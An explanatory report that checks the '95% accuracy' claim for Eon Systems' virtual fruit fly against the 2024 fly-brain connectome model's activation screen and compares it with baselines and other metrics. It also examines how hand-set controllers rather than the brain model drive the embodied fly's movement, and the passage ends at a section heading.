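JO-F neurons make a fly groom even though they hardly activate aBN1. Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) studied the wiring of touch neurons on the head in *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*. They found that JO-F neurons also connect directly to aBN2 and aDN2, so their signal may bypass aBN1 and still trigger grooming. They also found that touch-sensitive bristles on the antennae feed into the grooming circuit. Shiu and colleagues left those bristles out of their grooming simulations, so the simulations covered only part of what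 a dusty fly would feel.

A correct prediction in the grooming tests means that the right neurons in the brain respond, but it does not show how the forelegs would move. The new experiment recorded the activity of aBN1, and the evidence that these neurons cause grooming came from earlier studies.

### Phantom and Usnea

Shiu and colleagues looked for the causes of their model's mistakes, and two types of feeding neuron are particularly informative.

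Activating Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but activating it in the model has no effect on MN9. This is probably because the model's neurons have no resting activity. Phantom appears to inhibit Scapula, which appears to inhibit Roundup, a neuron that drives MN9. The researchers suspect that Phantom causes extension in a living fly by quieting Scapula, but in the model Scapula is already silent.

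This explanation is plausible but untested. The model also failed in the activation screen on Tentacular, another neuron modeled as inhibitory, which is consistent with the explanation.

In living flies, activating Usnea causes proboscis extension, and silencing it reduces the response to both sugar and water. The model predicted none of these effects. It also predicted that Usnea responds to sugar, but in recordings the neuron responded only to water.

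The researchers suspected that Usnea works by releasing neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. To check, they reduced the activity of the gene *Amontillado* in Usnea neurons alone. The gene codes for an enzyme that cells need to process neuropeptides. The flies behaved much as they did when the researchers silenced Usnea altogether, which suggests that its effect on feeding depends on a neuropeptide. Usnea also connects directly to the sugar and water neurons, so it may adjust how strongly they respond. However, nobody has identified the neuropeptide or shown that it acts there.

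Other scientists doubt how much detail such models can get right. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, argues that integrate-and-fire models of this kind can make predictions about populations of neurons but not about single cells. Thomas Clandinin, a Stanford neurobiologist who has compared simulations of the fly's visual system with recordings, makes a similar point in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. He says the simulations may give a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are not useful at a finer resolution. The feeding results are somewhat better than these assessments would suggest, since many correct predictions concern individual types of neuron. But those predictions are mostly about whether a neuron matters at all, which is much easier to get right than its exact activity.

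### Later tests of the same model

Researchers have also used the brain model to study other behaviors and checked some of its predictions in flies. Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, studied how a walking fly stops. Their paper appeared on the same day as the one describing the model, and the two share six authors, including Shiu, so the study is not an independent check of the model.

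The team had found three types of neuron that stop a walking fly and called them Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake. They activated these together with neurons that start walking, first in flies and then in the model. One of the starting neurons, P9, makes a fly walk forward while turning. Adding Foxglove removed the forward motion but not the turning, so the flies pivoted on the spot. In the model, Foxglove inhibited only one of the descending neurons that P9 strongly activates, oDN1. When the researchers activated a different starting neuron, which makes flies walk straight ahead, Foxglove strongly inhibited another descending neuron, BDN2.

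These simulations suggested that oDN1 and BDN2 drive forward walking. The team then bred flies in which they could control each neuron type with light. Activating either type made stationary flies walk, and BDN2 had a much stronger effect. Silencing BDN2 slowed freely walking flies, but silencing oDN1 did not. The model thus helped find two neuron types that can start walking, though flies seem to need only BDN2 for ordinary walking. Sapkal and colleagues suggest that oDN1 may be redundant or matter only in certain situations.

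The researchers also tested whether sugar activates the neurons that stop walking, as it should if flies stop to eat. In both the model and living flies, stimulating sugar-sensing neurons activated the Foxglove neurons strongly and the Bluebell neurons only weakly. Starved flies with silenced Foxglove neurons did not preferentially stay on a sugary surface, whereas normal flies did.

The model was less successful with Brake. It predicted that Brake would inhibit only some of the descending neurons that make a fly walk straight ahead, and BDN2 only weakly. In living flies, Brake stopped this kind of walking completely, probably because it also stiffens the leg joints by acting in the nerve cord, which the model doesn't include. Activating Brake even stopped walking in decapitated flies, whose legs can still step when researchers activate the right descending neurons.

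Sapkal and colleagues also used the model for head grooming. Stimulating the neurons of the head bristles strongly activated DNg12, a descending neuron that makes flies groom their heads with their front legs, but not Foxglove or Bluebell. Stimulating the sugar neurons did the opposite. DNg12 is a major source of input to the Brake neurons of the front legs, so the result fits the team's observation that flies use Brake to stand still while grooming. The check is indirect because the team recorded from Brake, not DNg12.

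In *From perception to valence*, a separate group, Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025), used the model to study how sugar becomes rewarding. They had found a pair of neurons, called fox, that flies seek to activate. If flies smell an odor while these neurons are active, they later prefer that odor. The group wanted to know whether fox carries sugar signals to the dopamine neurons that support this learning.

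In the model, stimulating the sugar neurons made some of those dopamine neurons fire. Silencing fox almost completely prevented this at every stimulation rate and weight per synapse the group tried. Silencing CB0233 alone, a type of neuron that lies between fox and the dopamine neurons, also blocked the response.

Experiments in flies matched the path through the brain that the model had predicted. Activating fox made the dopamine neurons respond, and blocking those neurons stopped flies from learning through fox. Flies can also learn to prefer an odor when researchers activate their sugar-sensing neurons, and blocking either fox or CB0233 weakened that learning. The model could not predict the learning itself, and the group had found fox by screening living flies, not by using the model.

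Walker and colleagues also ran the model, but they did no experiments on flies, so their study did not test its accuracy. In the model, they stimulated each of the four groups of taste neurons at a range of rates, and in most cases less than 1% of the brain's neurons fired. But at the highest rates, stimulating nine Ir94e neurons made about 6% of the brain's neurons fire. That result would be worth checking against recordings from living flies, because the model may overestimate how far activity spreads.

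## Where does 95% come from, and how good a score is it?

The 95% most likely comes from the activation screen, in which Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in the brain model and in living flies and checked whether each type lifts the rostrum. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95.3%. This is a good result, but less impressive than it sounds, because most of the types do not lift the rostrum. Someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92 of the 106, or 86.8%.

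### The activation screen

The researchers started from a collection of fly strains, called split-GAL4 lines, that each target one type of neuron. The collection covers 138 types in the subesophageal zone, the main feeding region of the brain. To simulate a type, they had to find the same cells in the FlyWire map. Two groups searched separately by comparing neuron shapes and kept only the types on which they clearly agreed, which left 106.

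For each type, the researchers activated the neurons with red light in ten flies and watched for five seconds for any movement of the proboscis. The person scoring the flies did not know which neurons the light was activating. If any fly responded, the researchers bred a second, independent batch and scored whether those flies lifted the rostrum. When they had several strains for a type, they used the one with the highest response.

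In the model, the researchers made all the neurons of one type fire at 50 Hz and recorded the firing of MN9, which lifts the rostrum. Any MN9 firing counted as a predicted "yes", and any lifting of the rostrum in the real flies counted as an observed "yes", even if only one fly in ten did it.

| | Rostrum lifted in flies | Rostrum did not lift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MN9 fired in the model** | 10 | 1 | 11 |
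| **MN9 did not fire in the model** | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| **Total** | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model made ten correct "yes" predictions (true positives) and 91 correct "no" predictions (true negatives). It wrongly predicted a response for one type (a false positive) and missed four types that do lift the rostrum (false negatives). Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were correct:

(10 + 91) / 106 = 101 / 106 ≈ 95.3%

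Three of the four misses were Phantom, Tentacular and Usnea, probably because the model lacks resting activity and neuropeptides.

### Is this the source of Eon's figure?

Eon's 95% probably comes from the 2024 paper by Shiu and colleagues, but Eon appears never to have documented its source. In the text of the paper, Shiu and colleagues write only that the model predicts the results of the screen "at greater than 90% accuracy", but their counts work out to 95.3%.

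The claim still closely matches the screen. In the post excerpted by Human Progress, Wissner-Gross wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The screen tested a movement, and its counts round to 95%.

The paper's tests of the model's assumptions also produced figures of 95%. When the researchers made every synapse 30% stronger, 95% of the altered model's predictions matched those of the original model. They got the same percentage when they weakened inhibition. These figures compare one simulation with another, so neither could support a claim about how accurately the model predicts real behavior.

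### How much better than always answering "no"?

A simulation in which MN9 never fired would score 86.8% on this screen, with 14 mistakes. The brain model made 5 mistakes.

The improvement comes from the 11 types for which the model predicted a response, ten of them correctly. A random selection of 11 of the 106 types would include, on average, one or two of the 14 that lift the rostrum, and would include ten or more about once in three billion tries. So the model clearly extracted useful information from the wiring.

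Biologists already knew that at least two of those 14 types, and perhaps several more, make flies extend the proboscis. But nobody had trained the model on those results, so correct predictions about them are still evidence in its favor.

Accuracy treats every correct answer alike, and here most of the correct answers are easy ones. Other measures, calculated from the same table, give a fuller picture:

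| Measure | Calculation | Brain model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 101 / 106 | 95.3% | 86.8% |
| Sensitivity | 10 / 14 | 71% | 0% |
| Specificity | 91 / 92 | 99% | 100% |
| Precision | 10 / 11 | 91% | Undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 85% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.77 | 0 |

The model found 71% of the neuron types that lift the rostrum. This share is its sensitivity, and it means the model missed more than a quarter of them. Specificity is the share of the types with no effect that it correctly ruled out. Precision is the share of its "yes" predictions that were right. It matters most to a biologist deciding which neurons to test next, because a candidate list with 91% precision would save a lot of work.

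Balanced accuracy gives the 14 types that lift the rostrum, as a group, the same weight as the 92 that do not. Always answering "no" gets all 92 right and all 14 wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The brain model's balanced accuracy is 85%, which is a fairer summary of its performance than 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance. The model answered "yes" for 11 of the 106 types, and the real answer was "yes" for 14. If these two sets of answers were unrelated, both would be "yes" for about 1.4% of types and both would be "no" for about 77.8%. They would therefore agree 79.2% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over that level, divided by the largest improvement possible:

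(95.3 − 79.2) / (100 − 79.2) ≈ 0.77

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model covers about three-quarters of that distance.

### How certain is the score?

With only 106 types, luck could have moved the score by several points. A 95% confidence interval (this 95% is unrelated to the model's score) is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Wilson's method, which Shiu and colleagues use for some of their feeding experiments, gives an interval of about 89% to 98% for the accuracy.

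The other measures are much less certain because they depend on fewer types. The interval runs from about 45% to 88% for sensitivity, which is based on 14 types, and from 62% to 98% for precision, which is based on 11. The screen therefore provides little evidence about whether the model would find half or nearly all of the neurons that can lift the rostrum.

These intervals also assume that the cell types are independent and represent some larger group, and neither assumption is quite right. Many feeding neurons connect to each other, so one error in the wiring could cause several wrong predictions. The researchers call their sample "non-biased" because they did not pick types for their expected effect, but it comes entirely from the feeding region and contains only 106 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the central brain.

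The choice of region matters because accuracy depends on how common the effect is. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 types in a larger sample could lift the rostrum, and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity. It would find about seven of the ten and wrongly pick about 11 others. Its accuracy would rise to 98.6%, but more than half of its "yes" predictions would be wrong, and always answering "no" would score 99%.

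### What counts as a "yes"

The screen recorded more detail than the score uses. For each type, the researchers plotted the firing rate of MN9 in the model and the fraction of flies that lifted the rostrum. The score reduces both to "yes" or "no", so a type that made one fly in ten lift its rostrum counts the same as one that made all ten do it.

The model's threshold for a "yes" is extremely low. The firing rate is an average over 30 one-second runs, so a single MN9 spike in any of them counts as a "yes", even though one spike would hardly lift a rostrum. A higher threshold would probably have produced fewer "yes" predictions, but the effect on accuracy would depend on which types it removed.

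The results from living flies are also uncertain. If activating a type of neuron lifts the rostrum in 10% of flies, a group of ten flies will show no response about 35% of the time. The second round of scoring could not correct such a miss, because it included only types that had produced some movement in the first round. A few of the 92 types recorded as having no effect may therefore have a weak one. If so, the model's one false positive could be correct, but some of the 91 "no" predictions counted as correct could be wrong.

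### Changing the stimulation rate

The researchers did not measure how fast the red light made each type of neuron fire, so it isn't obvious which rate to use in the model. They tried rates from 10 to 200 Hz and reported the full counts for 50 Hz. They do not explain in the text of the paper why they chose 50 Hz for the main comparison.

At 200 Hz, the model produced five more false positives. If nothing else changed, it was correct for 96 types. At 10 Hz, it predicted a response for only six types. The sentence reporting how many of those predictions were correct contains a slip ("of these five, six"), but it most likely means five of the six. The table below uses that reading.

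| Rate in the model | Predicted "yes" | Correct "yes" | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 6 | 5 | 90.6% | 36% | 83% | 0.46 |
| 50 Hz | 11 | 10 | 95.3% | 71% | 91% | 0.77 |
| 200 Hz | 16 | 10 | 90.6% | 71% | 63% | 0.61 |

(If all six predictions at 10 Hz were correct, the accuracy at that rate is 92.5% and the sensitivity is 43%.)

All three accuracies are above 90%, which may be why Shiu and colleagues wrote "greater than 90%". That is a more careful summary than 95%, the best of the three results. Even so, most of the change doesn't show up in the accuracy. At 10 Hz, the model missed nine of the 14 types that lift the rostrum, yet its accuracy fell by less than five percentage points.

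### The 91% and 84% scores

The paper also gives two broader scores. Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could compare with experiments, 91% were correct, or 84% without the activation screen. Shiu and colleagues gave the lower score because the great majority of types in the screen did not activate MN9, which makes a high score easier to reach.

The 91% matches the "91% behavior accuracy" that Andregg announced for the virtual fly. Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) reports that Alexander Bates, a Harvard Medical School neurobiologist who co-wrote the 2024 paper, complained that Eon Systems had still not explained the figure in its technical account.

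The paper's text gives these scores only as rounded percentages, but the likely counts are easy to work out. Leaving out the screen's 106 predictions leaves 58. Of those, 49 must be correct to give 84%, since 48 would give 83% and 50 would give 86%. Adding the screen's 101 correct predictions gives 150 of 164, or 91.46%, which rounds to the published 91%.

This is a reconstruction, and the individual results in the paper's supplementary tables could confirm or correct it. The match shows that the three scores are consistent with each other, but it doesn't prove that the researchers counted exactly 101 correct predictions in the screen, because a total of 149 would also round to 91%.

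The screen supplies 65% of the 164 predictions, so the 91% mostly reflects the screen's result. The 84% is more informative about the other experiments but less certain. With 49 of 58 predictions correct, the Wilson interval is about 73% to 92%.

The 84% may also partly reflect a lopsided set of answers, though in the opposite direction from the screen. The model made two predictions for each of ten types of neuron already known to respond to sugar and drive proboscis extension, and 18 of the 20 were correct. Always answering "yes" would have scored 20 out of 20, because researchers had selected these types for having both properties. These predictions seem likely to be among the 58 behind the 84%.

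The pooled scores also probably count some neurons more than once. Phantom and Usnea were two of the ten known types, and the model failed on both again in the screen, so the 164 predictions are not all independent. They also combine different kinds of result, such as whether a neuron responds to a taste and whether silencing it changes feeding, which makes "behavior accuracy" a loose name for the total.

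### Changing the model's assumptions

A model could score well because its builders happened to choose favorable settings. The setting most likely to have had this effect is the weight per synapse, which the researchers calibrated on MN9's response to sugar. The calibration affected how easily MN9 fires in the screen, and so how many types get a "yes", but it could not separate the right types from the wrong ones.

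Shiu and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by making the weight 30% smaller or larger. Separately, they raised and lowered the strength of inhibition relative to excitation by 50%. They compared each altered model with the same 164 experimental results.

| Change | Accuracy | Same predictions as the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | – |
| Synapses 30% weaker | 85% | 90% |
| Synapses 30% stronger | 88% | 95% |
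| Weaker inhibition | 88% | 95% |
| Stronger inhibition | 89% | 96% |

The table mostly supports the researchers' conclusion that the model is robust to these changes. No single change makes the predictions collapse, so the result does not depend on setting the weight to exactly 0.275 millivolts.

However, the drop to 85% is larger than it looks. By the reconstruction above, the original model made 14 mistakes in 164 predictions, and the model with weaker synapses made 24 or 25. In particular, the water-sensing neurons became much less able to activate MN9. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers adjusted the sensory stimulation to compensate for the new weight, for example by making the sugar neurons fire faster when they weakened the synapses.

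They did not similarly test the membrane time constant, the delay between neurons or the pause after each spike. They argued that changing these would mostly raise or lower firing rates overall, which they had already explored by varying the stimulation. Their argument is reasonable for a yes-or-no score, but it would not be enough for predictions about timing.

The assumption that glutamate always inhibits matters much more. When the researchers made all glutamate-releasing neurons excitatory instead, the false positive rate in the activation screen rose from 1% to 16%. The model then wrongly predicted an effect for about 15 of the 92 types that have none, up from one.

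That would erase the model's advantage over always answering "no". Even if the altered model found all 14 types that lift the rostrum, it would be right about at most 91 of the 106, or 85.8%. Lowering the weight per synapse might remove some of the extra false positives, but the researchers don't describe testing this.

Glutamate probably excites some neurons and inhibits others, but Shiu and colleagues write that nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the whole brain.

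## How is the virtual body controlled, and was its behavior ever scored?

In Eon's embodied fly, the brain model behind the 2024 scores only computes how the firing of some sensory neurons makes a few output neurons fire. Other programs determine when the sensory neurons fire and how the legs move. Neither Eon nor anyone else appears to have compared the embodied fly's movements with recordings of real flies, so its behavior has no accuracy score.

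### One turn of the loop

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, built the virtual body, NeuroMechFly, from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The model has 87 independent joints. MuJoCo, a physics engine, calculates how the body moves based on the forces at its joints, its weight and its contact with the ground.

Eon Systems describes a loop with four stages. Contact with something in the virtual world stimulates sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar, for example, stimulates taste neurons, and dust stimulates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds of the fly's time. Next, the program reads a few output neurons and passes their signals to the controllers, which move the joints while MuJoCo simulates the body for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly touches, and the loop starts again.

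Eon's brain model and virtual body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reports that each leg of a walking fly takes about 11 steps per second, so there are about six exchanges per step. That is probably often enough for starting, stopping and turning, but Eon acknowledges that it may be too slow for some behaviors. Flight is a likely example, because the wings beat about 200 times per second, or about three times between exchanges.

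Such short steps also make the output signals coarse. A neuron firing at 100 Hz produces only one or two spikes in 15 milliseconds, and there is only one DNa02 steering neuron on each side of the brain. Averaging over several steps would give a steadier signal, but Eon does not say whether it does this.

The brain model has no taste or touch receptors, so Eon had to choose which neurons each taste or touch stimulates and how fast they fire. Real flies extend the proboscis when their legs touch sugar, and Eon says that sugar on either the legs or the proboscis activates taste inputs to the brain. But in a model that includes the nerve cord, Minnick and colleagues found that the leg's sugar neurons supply only 0.02% of MN9's input and do not make it fire. In Muñoz Arias's simulations, the signal from sugar under the feet also failed to reach MN9. Eon does not specify which neurons it stimulates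 when a leg touches sugar. If it stimulates the proboscis's taste neurons, the fly will feed, but only because the programmers bypassed the leg's own pathway.

Eon handles vision differently. NeuroMechFly can already run Lappalainen and colleagues' 2024 model of the fly's visual system, which covers 64 types of neuron. Eon copies the activity this model predicts into the matching neurons of the brain model. Eon calls the copied activity "decorative" because it has little effect on the fly's behavior. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* identifies the visual model as the source of the flickering neurons in the March video. If so, much of the brain activity in the video had little effect on the movements shown next to it.

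### Which neurons control the body

Eon reads only a handful of the more than a thousand descending neurons, plus the motor neuron MN9.

| Output neurons | What they control in the virtual body | Tested by Shiu and colleagues in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Steering | No |
| oDN1 | Forward speed | No |
| Antennal descending neurons, including aDN1 | Grooming | Yes |
| MN9 | Feeding | Yes |

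The embodied fly spends much of the video walking and steering, which the 2024 scores don't cover. Even a perfect score on the feeding and grooming tests would not show that the brain model makes DNa02 fire at the right moment.

Other researchers have shown that each of these neurons can affect the behavior Eon assigned to it. Using oDN1 for forward speed is debatable, though, because BDN2 seemed to matter more for walking in Sapkal and colleagues' experiments. Muñoz Arias used BDN2, which he calls DNg100, to command a NeuroMechFly walking controller, and that fly walked. But when a controller produces the steps, almost any neuron can control forward speed if it fires when the fly should walk.

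Eon also had to decide how strongly each neuron affects movement, for example how sharply the fly turns when DNa02 fires at a given rate. Eon says it chose these mappings by hand and that they can be "somewhat arbitrarily chosen". It suggests that recordings from living flies could replace these guesses with measured relations between a neuron's firing and the resulting movement.

Eon also acknowledges the limits of reading so few neurons. Descending neurons work in groups, and some activate many others, so treating each one as a separate control leaves out much of what the brain sends to the body. The brain model can simulate that wider activity, but the virtual body does not respond to it.

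### What the controllers supply

The published version of the body comes with walking controllers. To make its gait realistic, Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroMechFly v2*, filmed a fly from three angles as it walked straight through a corridor. They extracted one step for each pair of legs and made the left and right sides symmetrical. Replaying these steps in a loop makes the virtual fly walk much like a real one.

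Their main controller uses six linked oscillators, one for each leg, to time the steps. A set of rules corrects a leg that gets stuck or stretches too far. The controller takes only two numbers as input, one for each side of the body, which set the speed and size of the steps. Unequal numbers make the fly turn. The brain model can therefore steer the fly without any information about its 87 joints.

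Eon says it slightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing walking controllers. It says the controllers were trained by imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy recorded movements. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the parts of the fly together using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get a higher reward.

These accounts may partly agree, because reinforcement learning can train a controller to imitate a recorded fly by rewarding it more the closer it stays to the recording. They differ on the link between the brain model and the controllers, which Eon says it set by hand. This matters because a trained link could learn to compensate for a poor brain model, as it did in the experiment that made a fly's body walk with a simulated worm's nervous system. A link set by hand cannot learn to do this, although its designers can still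 adjust it until the fly's behavior looks right.

Adding a simulated nerve cord would not remove the need for controllers, at least with current models. Muñoz Arias ran two connectomes that include the cord and let the leg motor neurons move a NeuroMechFly body directly. The legs resisted when pushed, and the front legs often alternated, but the fly could not hold itself up and tipped over when using all six legs. To make it walk, he had to add a NeuroMechFly controller that took commands from descending neurons, much as Eon did.

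His experiments also show how much walking speed can depend on the simulated body. For each of two connectomes, he kept the controller the same and changed only the actuators, the virtual motors or muscles that move the joints. The flies walked at 11.1 and 14.0 millimeters per second with a simple actuator, but at only 4.6 and 5.0 with a pair of simulated muscles at each joint. A realistic speed would therefore be weak evidence for the brain model unless the body had been checked separately.

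### From dust to grooming

The dust in the video is imaginary, so the program presumably keeps a count of how much has built up. Eon's programmers decided how dust accumulates and which touch neurons in the antennae it stimulates.

The next part comes from the connectome. The signal travels from the touch neurons through aBN1 and aBN2 to the descending neurons aDN1 and aDN2, a path that Shiu and colleagues tested in 2024.

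The program then reads the firing of the antennal descending neurons and starts the grooming controller. Eon set the strength of this link by hand. The controller moves the forelegs toward the antennae and back in a pattern learned from real flies. The brain model does not determine the path of the legs or how they avoid hitting each other.

Something must also stop the walking. In living flies, the Brake neurons help do this through the nerve cord, which Eon's fly lacks. Eon does not say what stops its virtual fly. oDN1 might fire less when the antennae are dusty, or the program might give grooming priority over walking.

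The fly can resume walking only if the program also reduces the dust as the forelegs brush the antennae. The touch neurons then stop firing, and the activity they caused soon fades.

The connectome thus supplies one step in this sequence, turning touch into a command to groom. One could check how much that step matters by silencing aBN1 in the embodied fly and seeing whether it grooms less, but Eon reports no such test.

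### Would a simple script look the same?

Critics of the demonstration have objected that the brain model could be replaced by a few lines of code that make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. With the same controllers, the video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation similarly argues that the connectome only switches pre-programmed movements on and off. It adds that there may be only one sensible action at each moment in the video, so the fly never has to choose.

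This objection is largely right about the video. Wang-Chen and colleagues had already shown that a NeuroMechFly body can navigate without a simulated brain. Their controller compared odor strength on the left and right sides of the head and turned the fly accordingly. The fly reached an attractive odor while avoiding two unpleasant ones. A similar rule for taste could steer Eon's fly to its banana.

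A later study shows how easily such a rule can go unnoticed. Muñoz Arias rebuilt another group's navigating fly, apparently the one by Minnick and colleagues, and traced its success to a hand-written rule. The simulated nervous system contributed only one number, indicating whether an odor was attractive or repellent. Eon's design is different, so this does not show that its fly works the same way, but Eon has not published enough detail to rule that out.

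Carboncopies Foundation also argues that the body can hide the brain model's errors, because the controllers turn noisy signals into regular steps. This is true of the gait but less true of steering, because a controller that receives the wrong turning command will walk the fly smoothly in the wrong direction. Turning toward food is therefore a better test of the brain model than leg movement, though a simple rule could also steer the fly toward food.

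The brain model has one advantage over a script, since nobody has to program in the effect of every stimulus. A script would include the effect of the Ir94e taste neurons on feeding, for example, only if its programmer already knew about it. But Shiu and colleagues predicted that effect from the activity of MN9, without a body, so the embodied fly adds little evidence for it.

In its technical account, Eon defended its design by comparing the descending neurons to a car's controls. Someone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about the car's motion without simulating the engine. Similarly, a few descending neurons could be enough to predict whether a fly will turn, speed up or groom.

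The comparison is a reasonable defense of using controllers. Biologists have found that activating particular descending neurons reliably produces particular behaviors, and a researcher studying how the brain chooses an action doesn't need to simulate every muscle. However, the accuracy of the embodied fly also depends on whether the brain model operates the controls as a real fly's brain would. Realistic movement doesn't show that it does, because the controllers generate the movement.

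### Attempts to rebuild the system

According to The Decoder, Eon held back the code that connects the brain model to the body, and it appears not to have released it since, so outsiders can't settle these questions by running it. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, the study of the worm's nervous system in a fly's body, complained that the study had "an undefined target" because Eon had not published a paper or detailed methods. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus who works on fly simulations, told The Transmitter that without the details, it is unclear whether Eon's fly is any more accurate than a random network.

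Several hobbyists and independent developers have built similar systems. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how its writer, who is not a neuroscientist, connected Eon's published brain code to NeuroMechFly on a laptop in about three days. In the resulting five-second clip, the fly moved forward in a sort of hopping shuffle and then turned slightly left. Each clip took at least ten minutes to produce.

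The code directly stimulated P9, a neuron that makes flies walk, so the fly would have moved forward with or without sugar. The writer had at first thought it was walking toward the sugar of its own accord. The slight turn may have the same cause, since activating P9 also makes real flies turn. If Eon's demonstration uses the same stimulation, as the writer believes, the programmers make the fly walk, not the taste of food.

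Grooming went worse. Stimulating the touch neurons of the antennae made the front legs flail, which looked nothing like a fly cleaning itself. The writer suspected errors in calculating the leg positions and collisions. The result shows that a signal in the right descending neuron is not enough to produce recognizable grooming, and that a good controller has to turn that signal into movement. But this was one person's quick attempt, so it does not show that Eon's version fails.

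Another project, *Embodied Drosophila*, combines a simulation of 138,639 neurons with the same virtual body. According to its website, the fly's behavior has "no hardcoded rules", but a bridge in the software converts the firing rates of descending neurons into modes of movement. When the giant fiber fires, the program lifts the fly by applying a force to its thorax. The site also lists male courtship song among the fly's behaviors, although the FlyWire connectome comes from a female. The project invites volunteers to compare the simulated behaviors with data from real flies, which suggests that nobody on the project has done so yet.

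A smaller project called *fly* uses no learning, and the firing of descending and motor neurons drives the legs. Its description reports no behavioral results.

These projects show that the published parts fit together and that a determined amateur can make the virtual fly move. None reproduces the full sequence in Eon's video or provides a measurement that could support an accuracy figure.

### Scoring movement against real flies

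Scientists can compare a virtual fly's movements with those of real flies. Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) did so in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, with a different virtual body from the one Eon used. Their controllers are artificial neural networks that do not use a connectome. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning to imitate recorded flies, then tested them on recordings left out of the training.

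The walking data came from videos of groups of flies in a small arena, filmed from above at 150 frames per second. Software tracked 13 points on each fly, including the tips of all six legs. This produced about 16,000 short recordings, or 80 minutes of walking. The researchers trained one network on about 13,000 of them and tested it on 3,200 others. The videos did not show how high the legs rose, so the researchers estimated the height from a separate side-view recording.

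For each test, the program gave the network the real fly's path as a series of steering commands, and the researchers measured how far the virtual fly strayed from that path. Its direction was off by a median of 4 degrees. The paper gives the median position error as 0.4 centimeters, but this may be a misprint for 0.4 millimeters. The researchers call the result accurate, which would be hard to justify if the error were 0.4 centimeters. The virtual fly is only 0.297 centimeters long, and a fly walking at 2 centimeters per second covers just 0.6 centimeters in 0.3 seconds, the approximate average length of a recording.

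They also compared the virtual fly's gait with that of real flies. Both kept more legs on the ground when walking slowly, with the virtual fly averaging 3.9 legs down at 1 centimeter per second and 3.1 at 4 centimeters per second. The order and timing of its steps also agreed well with those of real flies. Unlike real flies, it adjusted its front legs more when turning left than when turning right.

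For flight, the researchers used recordings of a larger species, *Drosophila hydei*, because these were the best available. The virtual fly followed 56 test flights with a median position error of 0.25 millimeters, about 8% of its body length, and a median orientation error of less than 5 degrees. The 56 tests represent only 28 real flights, because the researchers had doubled their data by adding a mirror image of each flight.

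The wings provided a stricter test because the researchers did not train the network to match the recorded wing movements. The virtual fly still turned as real flies do, by making small differences between its left and right wing strokes. But real flies changed their wingbeat rate by up to 40 beats per second during maneuvers, while the virtual fly changed its rate by no more than about 10, partly because the design limited its range.

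These results measure how well a trained controller follows a path it was given. They do not test whether a simulated brain would choose the same path, and the network that produced them contains no fly wiring.

Wang-Chen and colleagues compared their virtual fly with real flies in a way that comes closer to testing choices. They placed the virtual fly in a drifting plume of odor and gave it a search strategy that earlier researchers had proposed from studies of real flies. The fly switched between walking, stopping and turning depending on how often it met the odor. It came within 15 millimeters of the source in 9 of 100 trials. The researchers describe this as similar to the success rate of real flies, although the real flies had a larger arena and more time.

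In that study, the virtual fly used its leg movements to estimate how far it had walked and turned. Its estimates matched its true motion with R² values of 0.98 for distance and 0.96 for turning, where 1 is a perfect fit. Both the estimates and the true values come from the simulation, so these figures do not measure how closely the virtual fly resembles a real one.

A useful test of Eon's fly would focus on what the brain model controls. Researchers could measure how soon a fly starts to groom after something touches its antennae, how long it continues, and whether it turns toward the side where it tastes sugar. They could then repeat the test with a simple script in place of the brain model, keeping the same controllers. The script's score would be the baseline, just as the score from answering "no" every time was the baseline for the activation screen. If the brain model did no better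 than the script, the match with real flies would come from the controllers and the hand-written rules.

### Standards for judging fidelity

Developers often score a virtual animal by whether it completes a task, which can be a misleading measure of how lifelike it is. The fly built by Minnick and colleagues reached an average of 95% of the 32 odor sources in its test arenas. This 95% measures success at finding odors and is unrelated to Eon's figure. The search in the odor plume suggests that a real fly might do worse, so a virtual fly that always finds its food could be less realistic.

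The Carboncopies Foundation wants brain emulations judged by how closely their internal activity matches that of a living brain. It suggests checking, for example, whether the neurons that track a fly's heading behave as they do in a real fly, both during a task and at rest. This would be a demanding test for Eon's fly, since the brain model's neurons never fire at rest. The foundation acknowledges that the field has not agreed on a full list of criteria. It held a workshop on the problem in 2025, which Shiu attended, and is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to compare methods. In earlier work, the foundation called for ethical standards that would recommend a minimum set of standardized tests.

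In March 2026, Eon said it was drafting its own framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and uploads, and would ask others for comments. It expected to share the framework in the "medium-term future" but had apparently not published it by early December 2026.

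## How did the figure change between the 2024 paper and the April 2026 reports?

The scores in the 2024 paper describe predictions about individual types of neuron. By mid-April 2026, reporters were writing that a simulated fly copied a real one with 95% accuracy. The change took about six weeks. Eon's founders left out most of what Shiu and colleagues had tested, and reporters then applied the number to things nobody had measured.

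### Eon's two numbers

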